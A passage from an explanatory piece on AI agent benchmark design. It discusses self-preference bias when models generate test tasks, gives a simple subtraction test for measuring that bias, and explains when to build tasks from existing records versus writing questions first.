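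The bias doesn't appear on every dataset. Gill and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write their questions. On CondaQA, the three OpenAI models gained 9.3 points on average from the switch to generated questions, while the Llama and Qwen models gained 3.0. On DROP, the average gains were almost equal, at 20.7 points for the OpenAI models and 21.0 for the others.

No test of self-bias in agent benchmarks turned up either. Self-bias was possible in EnterpriseBench (2025), because GPT-4o wrote the tasks and many of the emails, GPT-4 was one of the graders, and several of the agents ran on OpenAI models. Checking the final state with a program would remove any bias from the grader. Using records written by people might reduce the rest, but nobody seems to have tested that.

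The test itself is simple. Models A and B each generate tasks from the same records, and both attempt both sets. The bias is

(A's score − B's score on A's tasks) − (A's score − B's score on B's tasks)

If model A leads model B by 10 points on A's own tasks and trails by 5 on B's, subtracting the second gap (−5) from the first (10) gives 15 points. The subtraction removes any general difference in ability between the models. Half of the result, 7.5 points, is the average advantage each model gets from its own tasks.

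### When to use each direction

Generating tasks from existing records is the better choice for testing lookups and routine changes in those records. For example, a company may want to know whether an agent can find things in its own systems. The objection that the records limit which tasks can be generated hardly applies there, because the company wants to test what its records contain. The method also suits benchmarks that need new tasks often, and it suits training data, where a faulty task does less harm. It requires plenty of records and enough expert time to check the generated tasks.

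Writing the question first is better when the score will help decide whether an agent can do a job without supervision. Testing how the agent handles missing facts, forbidden requests and unfamiliar problems is then too important to depend on what the records contain. It is also better when the records are thin, or when each task represents hours of professional work and a hundred dollars is a small price for getting it right.

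A benchmark meant to represent a whole occupation needs both tasks generated from records and tasks that start from a question. The builder can collect requests from people who do the job before looking at the records, then mark the ones that the records can answer. A pipeline can generate many versions of the marked requests, while experts write tasks for the rest and create whatever data those tasks need. The builder should publish a separate score for each group, since a combined score would mostly reflect whichever tasks were cheapest to make.
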